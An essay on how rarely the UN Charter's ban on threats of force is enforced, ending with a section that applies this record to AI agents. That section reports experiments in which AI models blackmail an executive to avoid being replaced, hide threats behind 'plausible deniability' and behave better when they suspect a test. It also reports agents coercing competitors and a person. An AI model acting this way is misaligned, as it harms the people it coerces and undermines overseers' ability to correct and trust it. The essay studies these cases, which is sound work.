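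The dissenters had a good argument, since by the time of the hearings the three governments could hardly have doubted that the Marshall Islands disagreed with them. Requiring the Marshall Islands to write a letter and start again would have changed nothing of substance. The court did not address whether a nuclear arsenal is a threat, a question the Marshall Islands had not raised. But the same requirement would apply to a claim about threats, so a state that wants to sue over one should first protest to the government that made it.

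### The Security Council and Iraq

The Security Council responded most firmly to a threat in October 1994, when Iraq moved troops towards Kuwait. Iraq had 40,000 to 50,000 soldiers in the area and wanted the UN to lift the sanctions it had imposed after the 1990 invasion. President Saddam Hussein had warned that if Iraqis went hungry he would "open the world's silos for them". Kuwait asked the Council on 6 October to condemn the threat, and the United States prepared to send at least 36,000 troops to the Gulf.

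On 15 October the Council unanimously adopted resolution 949 under Chapter VII. It condemned the deployments, demanded that Iraq return the units to their original positions, and forbade it to use its forces to threaten its neighbours again. Iraq withdrew without getting relief from the sanctions, and recognised Kuwait's borders in November. But Iraq had announced its withdrawal five days before the vote, as American forces were arriving, so those forces probably did more than the resolution to end the threat.

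Kleczkowska considers the American deployment an unlawful threat. Kuwait had appealed to the Council without formally invoking collective self-defence, but a promise only to defend Kuwait against an invasion would still have satisfied the symmetry rule. But the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, told the Council that the United States would take "all appropriate action" if Iraq failed to comply with the resolution. Iraq could have defied the resolution merely by keeping troops on its own soil, which is not an armed attack, and the Council had not authorised force. If Albright meant military action, the best example of the Council enforcing the ban relied on a threat that was itself hard to justify.

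The Council has seldom repeated what it did in 1994. Kleczkowska finds only a few resolutions that condemn threats specifically, rather than only in the stock phrase "threat or use of force". The book's examples are resolutions condemning military threats by Southern Rhodesia's white-minority government against Zambia in 1973 and Botswana in 1977. Both Rhodesia and Iraq were already under UN sanctions, so the Council did not have to break with a friendly government to condemn them. Sturchler found that the Council had never imposed formal sanctions in response to a threat of force.

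Governments that complain to the Council also ask for little. In 1987 Libya informed the Council of an American threat without requesting any action, and other states have asked only that the UN circulate their letters. Cyprus asked in 1964 for "appropriate measures" against Turkey but did not name any. Under Article 34 of the Charter, the Council may investigate a dispute, which would be useful when a government denies making a threat. Kleczkowska found, however, that complainants do not ask it to investigate.

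In June 2008 Iran wrote to the Security Council after an Israeli deputy prime minister, Shaul Mofaz, told a newspaper that Israel would attack if Iran continued its nuclear programme. The Council took no action on this letter or on later Iranian complaints about Israel. Yet in October 2005 its members had issued a statement that condemned a call by Iran's president for Israel's disappearance and recalled the Charter's ban on threats. Mofaz's threat was more specific than the president's call, since it named a condition and a response. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

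The General Assembly has been more willing to criticise Israel. It warned Israel in 1981, demanded in 1982 that it withdraw its threats against nuclear sites, and declared in 1983 that those threats violated the Charter. But the Assembly has never recommended sanctions over a threat.

### Panama, Venezuela and Greenland

In January 2025 Donald Trump declined to rule out using military or economic pressure to gain control of the Panama Canal and Greenland. In his inaugural address on 20 January he said of the canal, "we're taking it back". Panama wrote to the UN Secretary-General citing Article 2(4), and asked him to bring the matter to the Security Council. Panama held an elected seat on the Council but did not ask for a meeting, and the Council took no action. Trump had named a target and made a demand, but had not said he would use force, so Panama would have had to rely on the rules about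 implicit threats.

The threat to Venezuela was much plainer. The United States began gathering warships in the Caribbean in August 2025, and from September it attacked boats that it said were carrying drugs. On 16 December Trump announced a blockade of oil tankers under American sanctions, and wrote that Venezuela was surrounded by the "largest Armada ever assembled in the History of South America". He said the force would grow until Venezuela returned oil, land and other assets that he claimed it had stolen. A state's refusal to hand over property does not justify force, so this threat fails the symmetry rule even if every American claim to the property was sound.

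In October 2025 Venezuela told the Security Council that it expected an attack and asked for help. It asked again in December. The Council met both times and adopted nothing. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Council met again two days later, also without a decision. The United States could have vetoed any resolution at each meeting.

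Three days after the attack on Venezuela, the White House said that using the military to acquire Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, was "always an option". Denmark also had a seat on the Council, but it looked mainly to its European allies for support, and several of them sent small numbers of soldiers to Greenland. It had good reason to avoid the Council, where it would have had to accuse its most important ally in front of Russia and China and could not have won. On 21 January Trump said he would not use force.

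### Treaties signed under threat

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids treaties procured by unlawful threats or force. A state that keeps quiet after signing such a treaty can still object later, though it could lose that right if the treaty had been procured by fraud. The rule should therefore take away much of what a state can gain by threats, but governments and courts have hardly used it.

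The International Court of Justice considered the rule in 1973, in a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland. Iceland suggested that it had made a 1961 agreement under pressure from the British navy, which had been protecting trawlers in waters Iceland claimed. The Court agreed that a treaty concluded under the threat of force is void, but said it could not consider such a serious accusation when it was vague and unsupported by evidence. Iceland had offered no evidence because it refused to take part in the case.

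The Kumanovo Agreement of 9 June 1999 is a harder test, because force procured it in any ordinary sense of the word. Under NATO's bombing, Yugoslav commanders agreed to withdraw from Kosovo within eleven days and to admit an international force. NATO suspended the bombing the next day, once the withdrawal had begun. Russian and Finnish envoys helped persuade Slobodan Milosevic, but he would hardly have given up control of a province without the bombing and the prospect of more.

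Whether the agreement is void then depends mainly on whether NATO's force was unlawful. If it was, as the lack of Security Council authorisation suggests, Article 52 appears to apply. The rule against coerced treaties is also part of customary law, so it would be a weak defence to say that the Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states and that the other party at Kumanovo was an international military force. Accepting that defence would also let NATO's members avoid the rule by having their generals sign for them.

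On 10 June the Council adopted resolution 1244 under Chapter VII, demanding that Yugoslavia withdraw its forces and authorising the international presence. The resolution therefore bound Yugoslavia to do most of what it had promised at Kumanovo, even if the agreement was void. No government asked a court to annul the agreement, and after the resolution there was little to gain from doing so.

In Resolution 1244, the Security Council also told the UN administration in Kosovo to take account of the Rambouillet accords, the settlement Yugoslavia had refused to sign before the bombing. Kleczkowska calls the Council's willingness to benefit from such threats an "ignominious failure" to defend Article 2(4). The Council had to make arrangements for a territory from which hundreds of thousands of people had fled, and refusing would have punished them for NATO's conduct. The Council could still have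 said that its decision did not make the earlier threats lawful.

Kleczkowska uses Rambouillet to show that Article 52 can endanger peace. If Yugoslavia had signed under the threat of bombing, the accords would have been void, and anyone could have challenged a settlement that protected civilians and ended the fighting. A more basic difficulty is that a government weak enough to sign under threat is usually too weak to denounce the treaty afterwards, because doing so would invite the attack it signed to avoid. Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland under the Munich Agreement of 1938, and West Germany did not agree that the treaty was void until 1973, long after Germany had lost the war and the territory.

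### The crime of aggression

A leader who gains territory by threats alone does not commit the crime of aggression, because the crime's definition does not mention threats. Members of the International Criminal Court defined the crime in 2010 as planning, preparing, starting or carrying out a use of armed force that manifestly violates the Charter. The Court has been able to prosecute it since July 2018.

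Some lawyers think the words "planning" and "preparation" could cover certain threats, but the Court's rules require that the state actually commit the act of aggression. The omission of threats from the crime therefore leaves the most successful ones unpunished. When a leader masses an army and demands a province, the preparations become part of a crime if the target resists and the leader invades, but not if the target hands over the province without a fight.

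The International Law Commission had already dropped threats from its own draft code as too vague, but the African Union's 2005 defence pact defines a "threat of aggression" as any harmful conduct or statement that falls short of a declaration of war but might lead to aggression. This definition works as a reason for allies to help one another, which is how the pact uses it, but it is far too broad for convicting anyone of a crime.

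### What the surveys count

Court cases and resolutions are only a small part of what governments do about threats. Sturchler compiled a history of threats between states since 1945 from UN records, court rulings, scholarly work and the conduct of governments. Kleczkowska used a narrower test, including an act only if a state or international organisation had called it a threat of force. Most of the examples come from the target's complaints, though a few come from third states or governments that admitted making threats. Kleczkowska also accepted related phrases and lists seventeen of them, from "military threat" to "a threat of rocket attacks".

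This method excludes lawyers' own opinions about what counts as a threat. But it also excludes every threat that nobody reported, so it cannot be used to measure what share of threats goes unanswered. The 2017–2018 crisis between the United States and North Korea prompted the book, yet neither government accused the other of breaching Article 2(4).

Kleczkowska found that states complain about threats, most often to the Security Council, but that the Council usually only circulates the complaint. Threats that ended in war often came with demands the target could not or would not meet. In 1948 India expected Hyderabad, a princely state, to give up the independence it had claimed, and in 2003 the United States demanded that Iraq surrender weapons it did not have. Such threats served more to justify an attack than to avoid one. When no attack followed, it was usually impossible to tell whether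 the threat had worked or been a bluff.

Kleczkowska also compared how governments defended their threats with how they defended their use of force. Several NATO members offered legal arguments for bombing Yugoslavia in 1999, but none offered one for the months of threats beforehand, which they described as a useful part of diplomacy. However, no state has claimed that the ban has lapsed, and governments that make threats invoke it when others threaten them. Kleczkowska therefore concludes that the rule still binds states, though they may be "silently" contesting it.

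### Why so little happens

The British lawyers Nigel White and Robert Cryer think that governments often react to an unfulfilled threat with a "collective sigh of relief that actual force has not been used". If force does follow, governments complain about the force instead of the threat. For example, the General Assembly did not address Russia's build-up before the invasion of Ukraine, but condemned the invasion within a week. Relief is a weaker explanation when a threat lasts for months, as Venezuela's case shows, because governments have nothing yet to be relieved about.

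The explanation Sturchler stresses, vagueness, works best for implicit threats such as military exercises and troop movements. But a better definition would not have helped with Mofaz's threat to Iran or Trump's to Venezuela. Both were explicit, and the Council did no more about them than about implicit ones.

The American lawyer Oscar Schachter noted that unequal power is generally tolerated. Small states know that a large neighbour could hurt them, and few expect the law to remove this pressure. They may also depend on the same neighbour for trade or protection, as Panama does on the United States. This helps explain why complaints to the UN are so modest. Governments often trust other remedies more, such as buying arms or signing treaties. The American pacts with South Korea and the Philippines, for example, provide for consultation when one party faces an external attack.

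Powerful governments also have an interest in remaining able to threaten force, so they have little reason to support a strict precedent against such threats. Sturchler traces how the United States in particular came to argue after the Cold War that diplomacy with persistent law-breakers needed a credible threat of force. In 2013 the United States, Britain and France said such a threat had led Syria to promise to destroy its chemical weapons.

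The veto explains much of the Security Council's record on threats. Jager (2026), writing about the invasion of Ukraine, notes that Russia blocked a resolution that eleven of the Council's fifteen members supported. A state threatened by a permanent member, or by one of its close allies, can expect a veto too. But the veto does not apply in the General Assembly, which has also condemned few threats and could have debated Russia's build-up. Nor does the veto explain why complainants so rarely ask for an investigation. Unequal power is the more general explanation, since it affects both what weak states request and what strong states block.

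The Belgian lawyer Olivier Corten disputes the premise that states tolerate threats, arguing that they have usually condemned threats as well as uses of force. Kleczkowska's examples give him some support. The Soviet Union denounced American threats against Cuba in 1961, and Belarus and Ukraine objected to NATO's threats against Yugoslavia before the bombing began. Counting only UN resolutions would miss protests like these.

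Corten is right that states protest threats more often than the UN's formal record suggests. But many of the protests came from the target or its friends, and few governments criticised threats by their own allies. The protests are good evidence that states regard the ban as law, but much weaker evidence of enforcement, because a government that makes a threat can expect its rivals to condemn it whether or not it is legal.

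## Does a seldom enforced ban still change behaviour?

States may obey a rule that nobody enforces, and lawyers have long argued about whether they obey this one. In *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), the American lawyer Thomas Franck argued that the rule had died because governments, above all those of the superpowers, had put their national interests ahead of it. Much of the evidence came from the superpowers' own regions, where the United States had intervened in Guatemala and the Dominican Republic, and the Soviet Union in Czechoslovakia. Each had argued that such matters belonged to its regional bloc.

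Another American lawyer, Louis Henkin, replied in 1971 that Franck had declared the rule dead too soon. He conceded that it was in grave condition but argued that it had guided states' behaviour and deterred some violations.

Franck counted violations, which everyone could see, while Henkin had in mind wars and threats that had not happened, which leave little evidence. *Force And The Charter*, a lecture Stone gave in the 1970s, agreed with Franck that threats and force were still a main instrument of policy, but called Franck's title misleading. Stone doubted that the Charter outlaws force as widely as most lawyers believe. If it does not, some of the acts Franck counted did not violate it.

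Deciding between Franck and Henkin would require knowing what governments would have done without the rule. Archives might show officials dropping a threat because their lawyers had called it illegal. Statistics could also help if they separated lawful threats from unlawful ones. Fear of nuclear war should make governments more cautious about both kinds, while a working ban should reduce unlawful threats more than lawful ones. Unlawful threats should also fail more often if the ban helps their targets resist. If both kinds have risen and fallen together since 1945 and succeeded about equally often, Franck has the better case.

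### Counting threats

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases, about 2.5 a year, in which a state explicitly demanded that another state change the status quo in some material way and backed the demand with a threat of military force. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41 per cent. Threats accompanied by troop movements or other displays of force succeeded half the time, and the rest one time in eight.

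The five years with the most cases were 1935 to 1939, when Germany and Japan were expanding. The Kellogg-Briand Pact had banned war but not threats. The lower numbers since 1945 are weak evidence that the Charter made a difference, because Germany and Japan were already ignoring the ban on war, and a ban on threats would probably not have stopped them. There were also quiet periods both before and after 1945. The late 1920s and early 1950s together produced only six cases.

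Dziubinski (2004), in *Compellence*, found that from 1946 to 2001 states kept trying to compel one another at about the historic rate, but their successes fell rapidly after the Second World War and stayed low. The Charter could explain this pattern if it did little to restrain strong states but helped weak ones to refuse. Another possible explanation is that weak states had found powerful allies, as many did during the Cold War.

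Sechser's rules for listing threats exclude many of those that matter most here. They leave out cases in which the threatening state never stated its demand, because such a threat might fail only because it was misunderstood. If governments responded to the Charter by hinting at their demands, the list would show fewer threats even though coercion had continued. Sechser also excluded deterrent threats, while accepting that whether a threat counts as deterrent can depend on who is judging it. When the United States threatened China in the 1950s, Americans believed they were defending Taiwan, but China could see the threats as an attempt to make it accept the division of the country.

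Sechser also did not record whether each threat was lawful. Britain's demand that Argentina leave the Falklands therefore counts the same as South Africa's demands in the 1980s that its neighbours stop supporting the African National Congress, the movement fighting apartheid. Until someone sorts the cases by lawfulness, the list cannot provide the comparison needed to test Henkin's claim.

### Do nuclear weapons help states to coerce?

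If a nuclear arsenal let a state extract concessions from others, tolerating deterrence would have defeated much of the purpose of banning threats. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used the same list to test whether arsenals have this effect. They defined success more strictly, requiring the target to meet every demand without the threatening state using force.

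| Situation of the threatening state | Success rate in this situation | Success rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| It has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| It has nuclear weapons and its target does not | 16% | 33% |
| It has nuclear weapons (estimate with other factors held equal) | 29% | 41% |
| It has nuclear weapons (estimate for threats against non-nuclear targets) | 24% | 40% |

The other factors included conventional military strength, past conflict between the two states, the importance of the issue and displays of force. Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that nuclear weapons do not help threats succeed. Counting warheads, or accepting partial compliance as a success, did not change this result. They did not conclude that the weapons make threats less effective, because the gap in the third row was not statistically significant.

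Harder demands do not seem to explain why nuclear-armed states' threats fail. Only 51 per cent of their demands concerned territory or the target's leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other states. Some of their failures also involved demands that the target could easily have met. In 1979 the United States could not make Iran release the hostages from the US embassy in Tehran, although releasing them would have done little harm to Iran's security.

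A harder problem is that a weak state may give way before anyone threatens it, and such cases are missing from the list. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to allow for this by jointly estimating the chance of a threat and its chance of success. Their conclusion held, but no statistical model can recover much about concessions that nobody recorded.

Their explanation is that nuclear weapons can destroy a city but cannot take a province intact or free a hostage. Using them for anything less than survival would also do the user enormous political damage, so the target does not believe the threat. International condemnation is part of that damage, so law could have some effect. But they mean condemnation of nuclear use, which would probably follow even if Article 2(4) did not mention threats.

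In 2013 Matthew Kroenig, another American political scientist, found instead that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail in crises between nuclear-armed states. Sechser and Fuhrmann object to the database behind this finding because about 85 per cent of its crises contain no coercive threat. The database records the rescue of hostages from the Congo in 1964 as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. It also counts the 1991 Gulf War as a success for the American-led coalition, even though the war took place only because Iraq had rejected the coalition's ultimatum.

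These are good reasons not to use Kroenig's result as evidence about explicit threats. But a state can prevail in a crisis without making a formal demand, so a larger arsenal might still help in ways that Sechser's list does not capture. Downes and Glaser (2024) take a position between the two in *Compelling with the Bomb*. They find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30 per cent of the time, and argue that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should make success more likely.

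### What happened to conquest

The Charter's drafters wanted above all to stop states from taking territory, and many scholars think they largely succeeded. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, attributes the sudden drop in conquest after the Second World War to a norm against it.

*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) used more complete data than earlier studies and found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rarer, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than those studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, increasingly choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman infers that states have become wary of aggression that is likely to cause a war, but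 not of changing borders.

This strategy is called a *fait accompli*. The state takes what it wants and leaves the other side to decide whether to fight. Altman's earlier *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) found that states seized territory this way 112 times between 1918 and 2016, whereas publicly declared threats produced only 13 transfers of territory. The transfer of the Sudetenland under threat, which did so much to justify a ban on threats, was therefore unusual. Private threats may have produced other transfers, but they can't easily explain such a large gap.

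According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, adds data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. It traces many of them to leaders' concern for their image, to domestic politics and to ambitious officers. Such motives would weaken the effect of a legal rule, because an officer who seizes an island to win promotion may give little thought to his country's reputation at the UN.

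RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm against conquest as a pillar that is "now crumbling" and warns that letting Russia keep Ukrainian land could tempt others. Conquest is "back" in the sense that Russia tried to take a whole country, which had become rare, but Altman's evidence indicates that smaller conquests had never stopped.

Other recent work questions whether 1945 was the turning point. In *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, Goettlich (2025) challenges the usual view that conquest was normal in the nineteenth century and examines how imperial powers of that period refrained from it. If they already observed limits among themselves, some of the restraint credited to the Charter predates it.

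### Why the numbers do not isolate the ban on threats

None of these studies measures the effect of banning threats. The Charter banned threats and force in the same sentence, so no UN member has ever been bound by only one of the bans. A fall in conquest could be due to the ban on force alone.

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious rival explanation. They arrived in the same year as the Charter, so comparing the years before and after 1945 cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the bomb. The Cold War alliances followed soon after and gave many small states a protector. Conquest may also have become less profitable as wealth came to depend more on trade and skills than on land. UN membership also grew from 51 to 193, so a steady number of threats could mean fewer threats per state.

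Countries outside the nuclear alliances provide a partial test. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a book chapter on the developing world, examines the claim that the norm has made states less likely to disappear since 1945. When it leaves out developed countries, the earlier finding no longer holds for sovereign states, only for "territorial contenders", rulers who control land without being recognised as states. A norm between states should protect states first, so this result counts against the simplest version of Henkin's argument. It does not refute the argument, because sovereign states in the developing world may already have been fairly safe from conquest.

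### Justifying, refusing and disguising threats

Since the statistics cannot settle the matter, it helps to look at how an unenforced rule might influence a government.

A government may feel obliged to present its threats as defensive. When Madeleine Albright warned Iraq at the Security Council in October 1994, she cited Article 51 as well as the Council's resolutions. Such a justification can restrain the state that offers it. If a government says it will fight only in self-defence, critics can hold it to that, and it will find it harder to use the same justification to demand territory.

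But states are under much more pressure to justify force than threats. Jager points out that Russia defended even its invasion of Ukraine in the language of the Charter, so it apparently still thought the rule worth appealing to. NATO's members gave no legal defence of their threats to Yugoslavia. Kleczkowska quotes the American representative telling the Security Council in October 1998 that "a credible threat of force was key" to the agreements reached that month, which suggests that the United States did not feel bound to justify the threat.

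The ban may do more for the state being threatened. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin, and Britain told the Security Council that the Soviet Union was using the threat of force to stop the other occupying powers from exercising their rights, contrary to Article 2. In September 2002 Georgia complained of an "undisguised threat of force" after President Putin spoke of acting against fighters in the Pankisi Gorge, a valley near the Russian border. A threatened state that appeals to the Charter can present its refusal to give in as a defence of every state's rights. Other governments can then support it without deciding who is right in the underlying dispute.

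Neither case shows that the legal argument changed the outcome. An airlift kept Berlin supplied until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in 1949. Georgia hosted American military trainers in 2002 and sent its own forces into the gorge.

The evidence that outside support matters in general is better. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, a study by Paul Hensel and two colleagues, uses two centuries of treaties to measure how widely states had accepted the norm of respecting one another's territory. It finds that the norm reduced conflict, mostly through pressure from other states that had accepted it rather than through a treaty's direct effect on its signatories. This fits Dziubinski's finding that success fell while attempts continued. But third states do not always apply this pressure. Jager notes that many countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America refused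 to join the sanctions on Russia and kept trading with it.

The ban may also push threats into forms that a government can deny. In 2014, soldiers without insignia surrounded Ukrainian bases in Crimea while Russia denied that they were its own. Everyone on the peninsula could see what would happen to a garrison that fought back, so Russia threatened force without openly telling Ukraine to hand over Crimea or face an attack. The US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* puts Ukraine's loss at about 10,000 square miles, two million people and most of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty.

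Such evasion should not be counted as a success for the rule. A state that disguises its threat cannot easily state its terms or set a public deadline, and it may have to settle for what it can take before others react. If these limits keep ambitions small, fewer people die. But the target also loses the warning that an ultimatum provides. A government that receives an ultimatum, however unlawful, learns what it must do to avoid a war and has time to decide. A sudden seizure gives it neither advantage, and Altman's book attributes many wars since 1945 to seizures by states that misjudged how the other side would respond.

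The ban on threats was meant to stop states from gaining by intimidation, so it fails in cases like Russia's seizure of Crimea, even if the ban on force has had some effect. It is also uncertain how much the Charter influenced Russia's decision to disguise the operation. States were already seizing land by surprise between the world wars, when no general rule banned threats, and surprise gives the victim no time to prepare.

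### Did tolerating deterrence save the rule?

No treaty exempts nuclear deterrence from Article 2(4). Most governments have not called it illegal, and the International Court of Justice declined to rule on it. This tolerance may have preserved the rule. If the UN had insisted in the 1950s that the ban covered every nuclear posture, the United States and the Soviet Union would not have disarmed. They might have declared themselves no longer bound by it, or claimed a general right to make threats for security.

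Such a claim could have damaged the ban more than silence did. Kleczkowska finds that the ban on threats has not lapsed through disuse (*desuetude*), because UN members never agreed to end it and no opposing custom has replaced it. Franck's verdict was therefore legally wrong, although a rule in force can still have little influence.

The argument against tolerating nuclear deterrence is that it exempted the most frightening threats of the most powerful states, and showed other states that a threat becomes acceptable once its maker calls it deterrence. In the treaty study by Hensel and colleagues, treaties that banned only violent territorial gains, without guaranteeing territory in general, were associated with more conflict, which gives some support to the worry about partial rules. But states may have signed those treaties because they already expected trouble, so the treaties may not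 have caused the conflict.

How much tolerating nuclear deterrence weakened the ban depends on what nuclear threats can achieve. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons add little to a state's power to extract concessions. If they are right, tolerating deterrence narrowed the ban, but the ban could still cover most of what its drafters feared, which was a strong state taking a weak one's land by intimidation.

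Their evidence does not cover deterrent threats that protect an unlawful gain, such as Russia's nuclear threats over the Ukrainian land it has annexed. Such threats may work better than nuclear blackmail because the other side only has to stay away. The symmetry rule prohibits them, but if other governments treat them as ordinary deterrence, a state with nuclear weapons can seize territory by surprise and then hold it with nuclear threats.

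## What does this record imply for banning threats among AI agents?

Companies increasingly give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions, including dealing with other agents. Agents that trade or negotiate for rival owners could gain by threatening one another, as states did before 1945. Banning such threats is an obvious remedy, but the weak enforcement of Article 2(4) is a reason to doubt that a ban would work. No court has applied the Charter's rules to dealings between AI agents, so any lesson from states rests on analogy.

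### Why ban threats between agents?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists coercion and extortion among the ways AI systems could come into conflict. An agent might threaten to reveal a person's secrets, or to hack another agent and limit its resources. If AI improves faster at hacking than at defence, such threats will become easier to make and more common.

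*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but would cost her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob thinks the chance that she will press it is above 10 per cent, his expected loss from refusing is more than $1,000, so paying is cheaper. But he has some reason to doubt her, because once he has refused, pressing the button would lose her $500 and gain her nothing, unless she wants a reputation for carrying out threats.

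AI agents may be able to remove that doubt. An owner could deploy an agent whose instructions the other side can read and nobody can change, which would bring *p* close to 1. This ability could also be beneficial, since two agents could each commit to cooperate only if the other does. But DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that several parties could also lock in incompatible demands and be unable to back down.

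The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group behind that agenda, has mostly looked for ways to make such conflicts less harmful. Its *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) suggests giving an agent an extra, meaningless goal that it would try to protect like its real ones. A threatener would then target the meaningless goal, and carrying out the threat would do no real damage. This helps when the agent refuses to give in, but an agent that cares about the extra goal may still give in to protect it. A ban would instead try to stop agents from making threats at all.

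### Do AI models make threats?

The best-known evidence comes from experiments in *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 paper by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", an agent that monitors a fictional company's email. In the main test, Alex learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace it with a system that had opposite goals, and that Johnson was having an affair. The researchers also closed off honest solutions by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached.

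Each model went through this scenario 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Johnson 96 times, GPT-4.1 80 times, Qwen3-235B 9 times, and Llama 4 Maverick never. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed him.

These rates show that a model can find and use a threat without anyone suggesting it, but they do not predict how often agents will blackmail people in ordinary work, because the researchers had adjusted the scenario until two Claude models misbehaved often.

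The researchers also tried something close to a ban. When they told Claude Opus 4 not to spread personal affairs "or use them as leverage", its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 follow-up on 22 models, repeated the scenario with a more general instruction not to endanger human safety. The table shows Anthropic's result alongside some of the new ones.

| Model | Blackmail rate without the instruction | Blackmail rate with it |
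|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic's test) | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

So a written rule greatly changes how some models behave but has little effect on others. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study blackmailed in 0 or 1 per cent of runs under every condition, even when the researchers told them that no human would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95 per cent of runs without the instruction.

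The near-zero scores may make the newer models look better behaved than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in all 100 runs, and models can behave better when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's original experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the scenario was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it said the scenario was an evaluation.

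At least one agent has tried to coerce someone outside a laboratory. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an autonomous agent's code contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. In the Charter's terms this was closer to force than to a threat, because the agent did the harm first.

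In all these cases the target was a person. Agents have also threatened each other in simulations run by the company Andon Labs, in which each agent manages a vending machine business. According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of one such test, the agents' instructions included a warning that only the most profitable would keep operating after a year. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar scheme planned by a later model, Claude Fable 5.

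Models threatened each other far more often in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where they played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

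At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. These threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and strikes as well as threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always used tactical nuclear weapons and won 75 per cent of the time. A model that obeys a ban during testing without time pressure might therefore break it when it is about to lose.

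Payne's games encouraged aggression because they rewarded territorial gains and, in some scenarios, the attacker was told that its opportunity might not come again. The results are a reason to want a rule against threats, at least for agents in fierce competition, but they do not show whether it would work, because Payne did not compare games with and without one.

### Does the Charter's record count against a ban?

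The objection from international law can be set out as an argument:

1. States and courts have almost never enforced the Charter's ban on threats.
2. A ban that nobody enforces does not change behaviour.
3. The causes of weak enforcement among states would also be present among AI agents.
4. So a ban on threats among AI agents would not change their behaviour.

The first premise is true of courts and sanctions, though governments protest. The second is unproven for states, because no study has isolated the effect of the ban, and it is false for some AI models. A sentence in GPT-4.1's instructions cut its blackmail rate from 91 to 9 per cent without any punishment. But DeepSeek Chat ignored the same sentence, so a ban covering many kinds of agent would also need enforcement. The argument then depends on the third premise.

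### Which causes carry over?

Enforcement among states is weak partly because "threat" has no agreed definition. The problem is worse for agents because the Charter bans only threats of armed force, which agents rarely have, so it offers no model for judging Mythos's threat to cut off supplies. A ban for agents would need its own list of harmful acts, such as deleting data or breaking into accounts. A version of the symmetry rule could then bar agents from threatening any act they are forbidden to commit.

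Blackmail exposes a gap in that rule. In many countries a person may lawfully tell a woman that her husband is having an affair, and may lawfully ask the husband to keep a computer system running, but it is a crime to threaten to tell her unless he does so. The symmetry rule would allow this threat because the disclosure itself is permitted. An owner can close the gap by forbidding the agent to disclose private information or to use it as leverage, as Anthropic's instruction did.

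Other cases are harder to classify. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the lines between extortion, trade and "legitimate" threats such as criminal prosecution are blurred. For example, an agent makes a threat when it says it will report a fraud unless the other party corrects its accounts, but few people would want to ban that kind of threat.

However, a company that runs an online marketplace could define threats among AI agents without the consent of 193 governments, test the definition on thousands of disputed messages and revise it the following week. Researchers already use models to sort transcripts into blackmail and acceptable persuasion, so vagueness should be less of an obstacle than it was for the International Law Commission.

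The problem of deniable threats applies to AI agents almost unchanged. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Johnson that it had information that could affect "corporate and personal outcomes", and that the next seven minutes would decide whether they handled the matter professionally. It did not mention the affair, and in its notes it praised the draft for keeping "plausible deniability". In the 2026 follow-up, Gemma 3 12B impersonated an employee and named Johnson's wife but only hinted at the affair. If a ban punished only explicit threats, agents under pressure to succeed would probably learn to make veiled ones.

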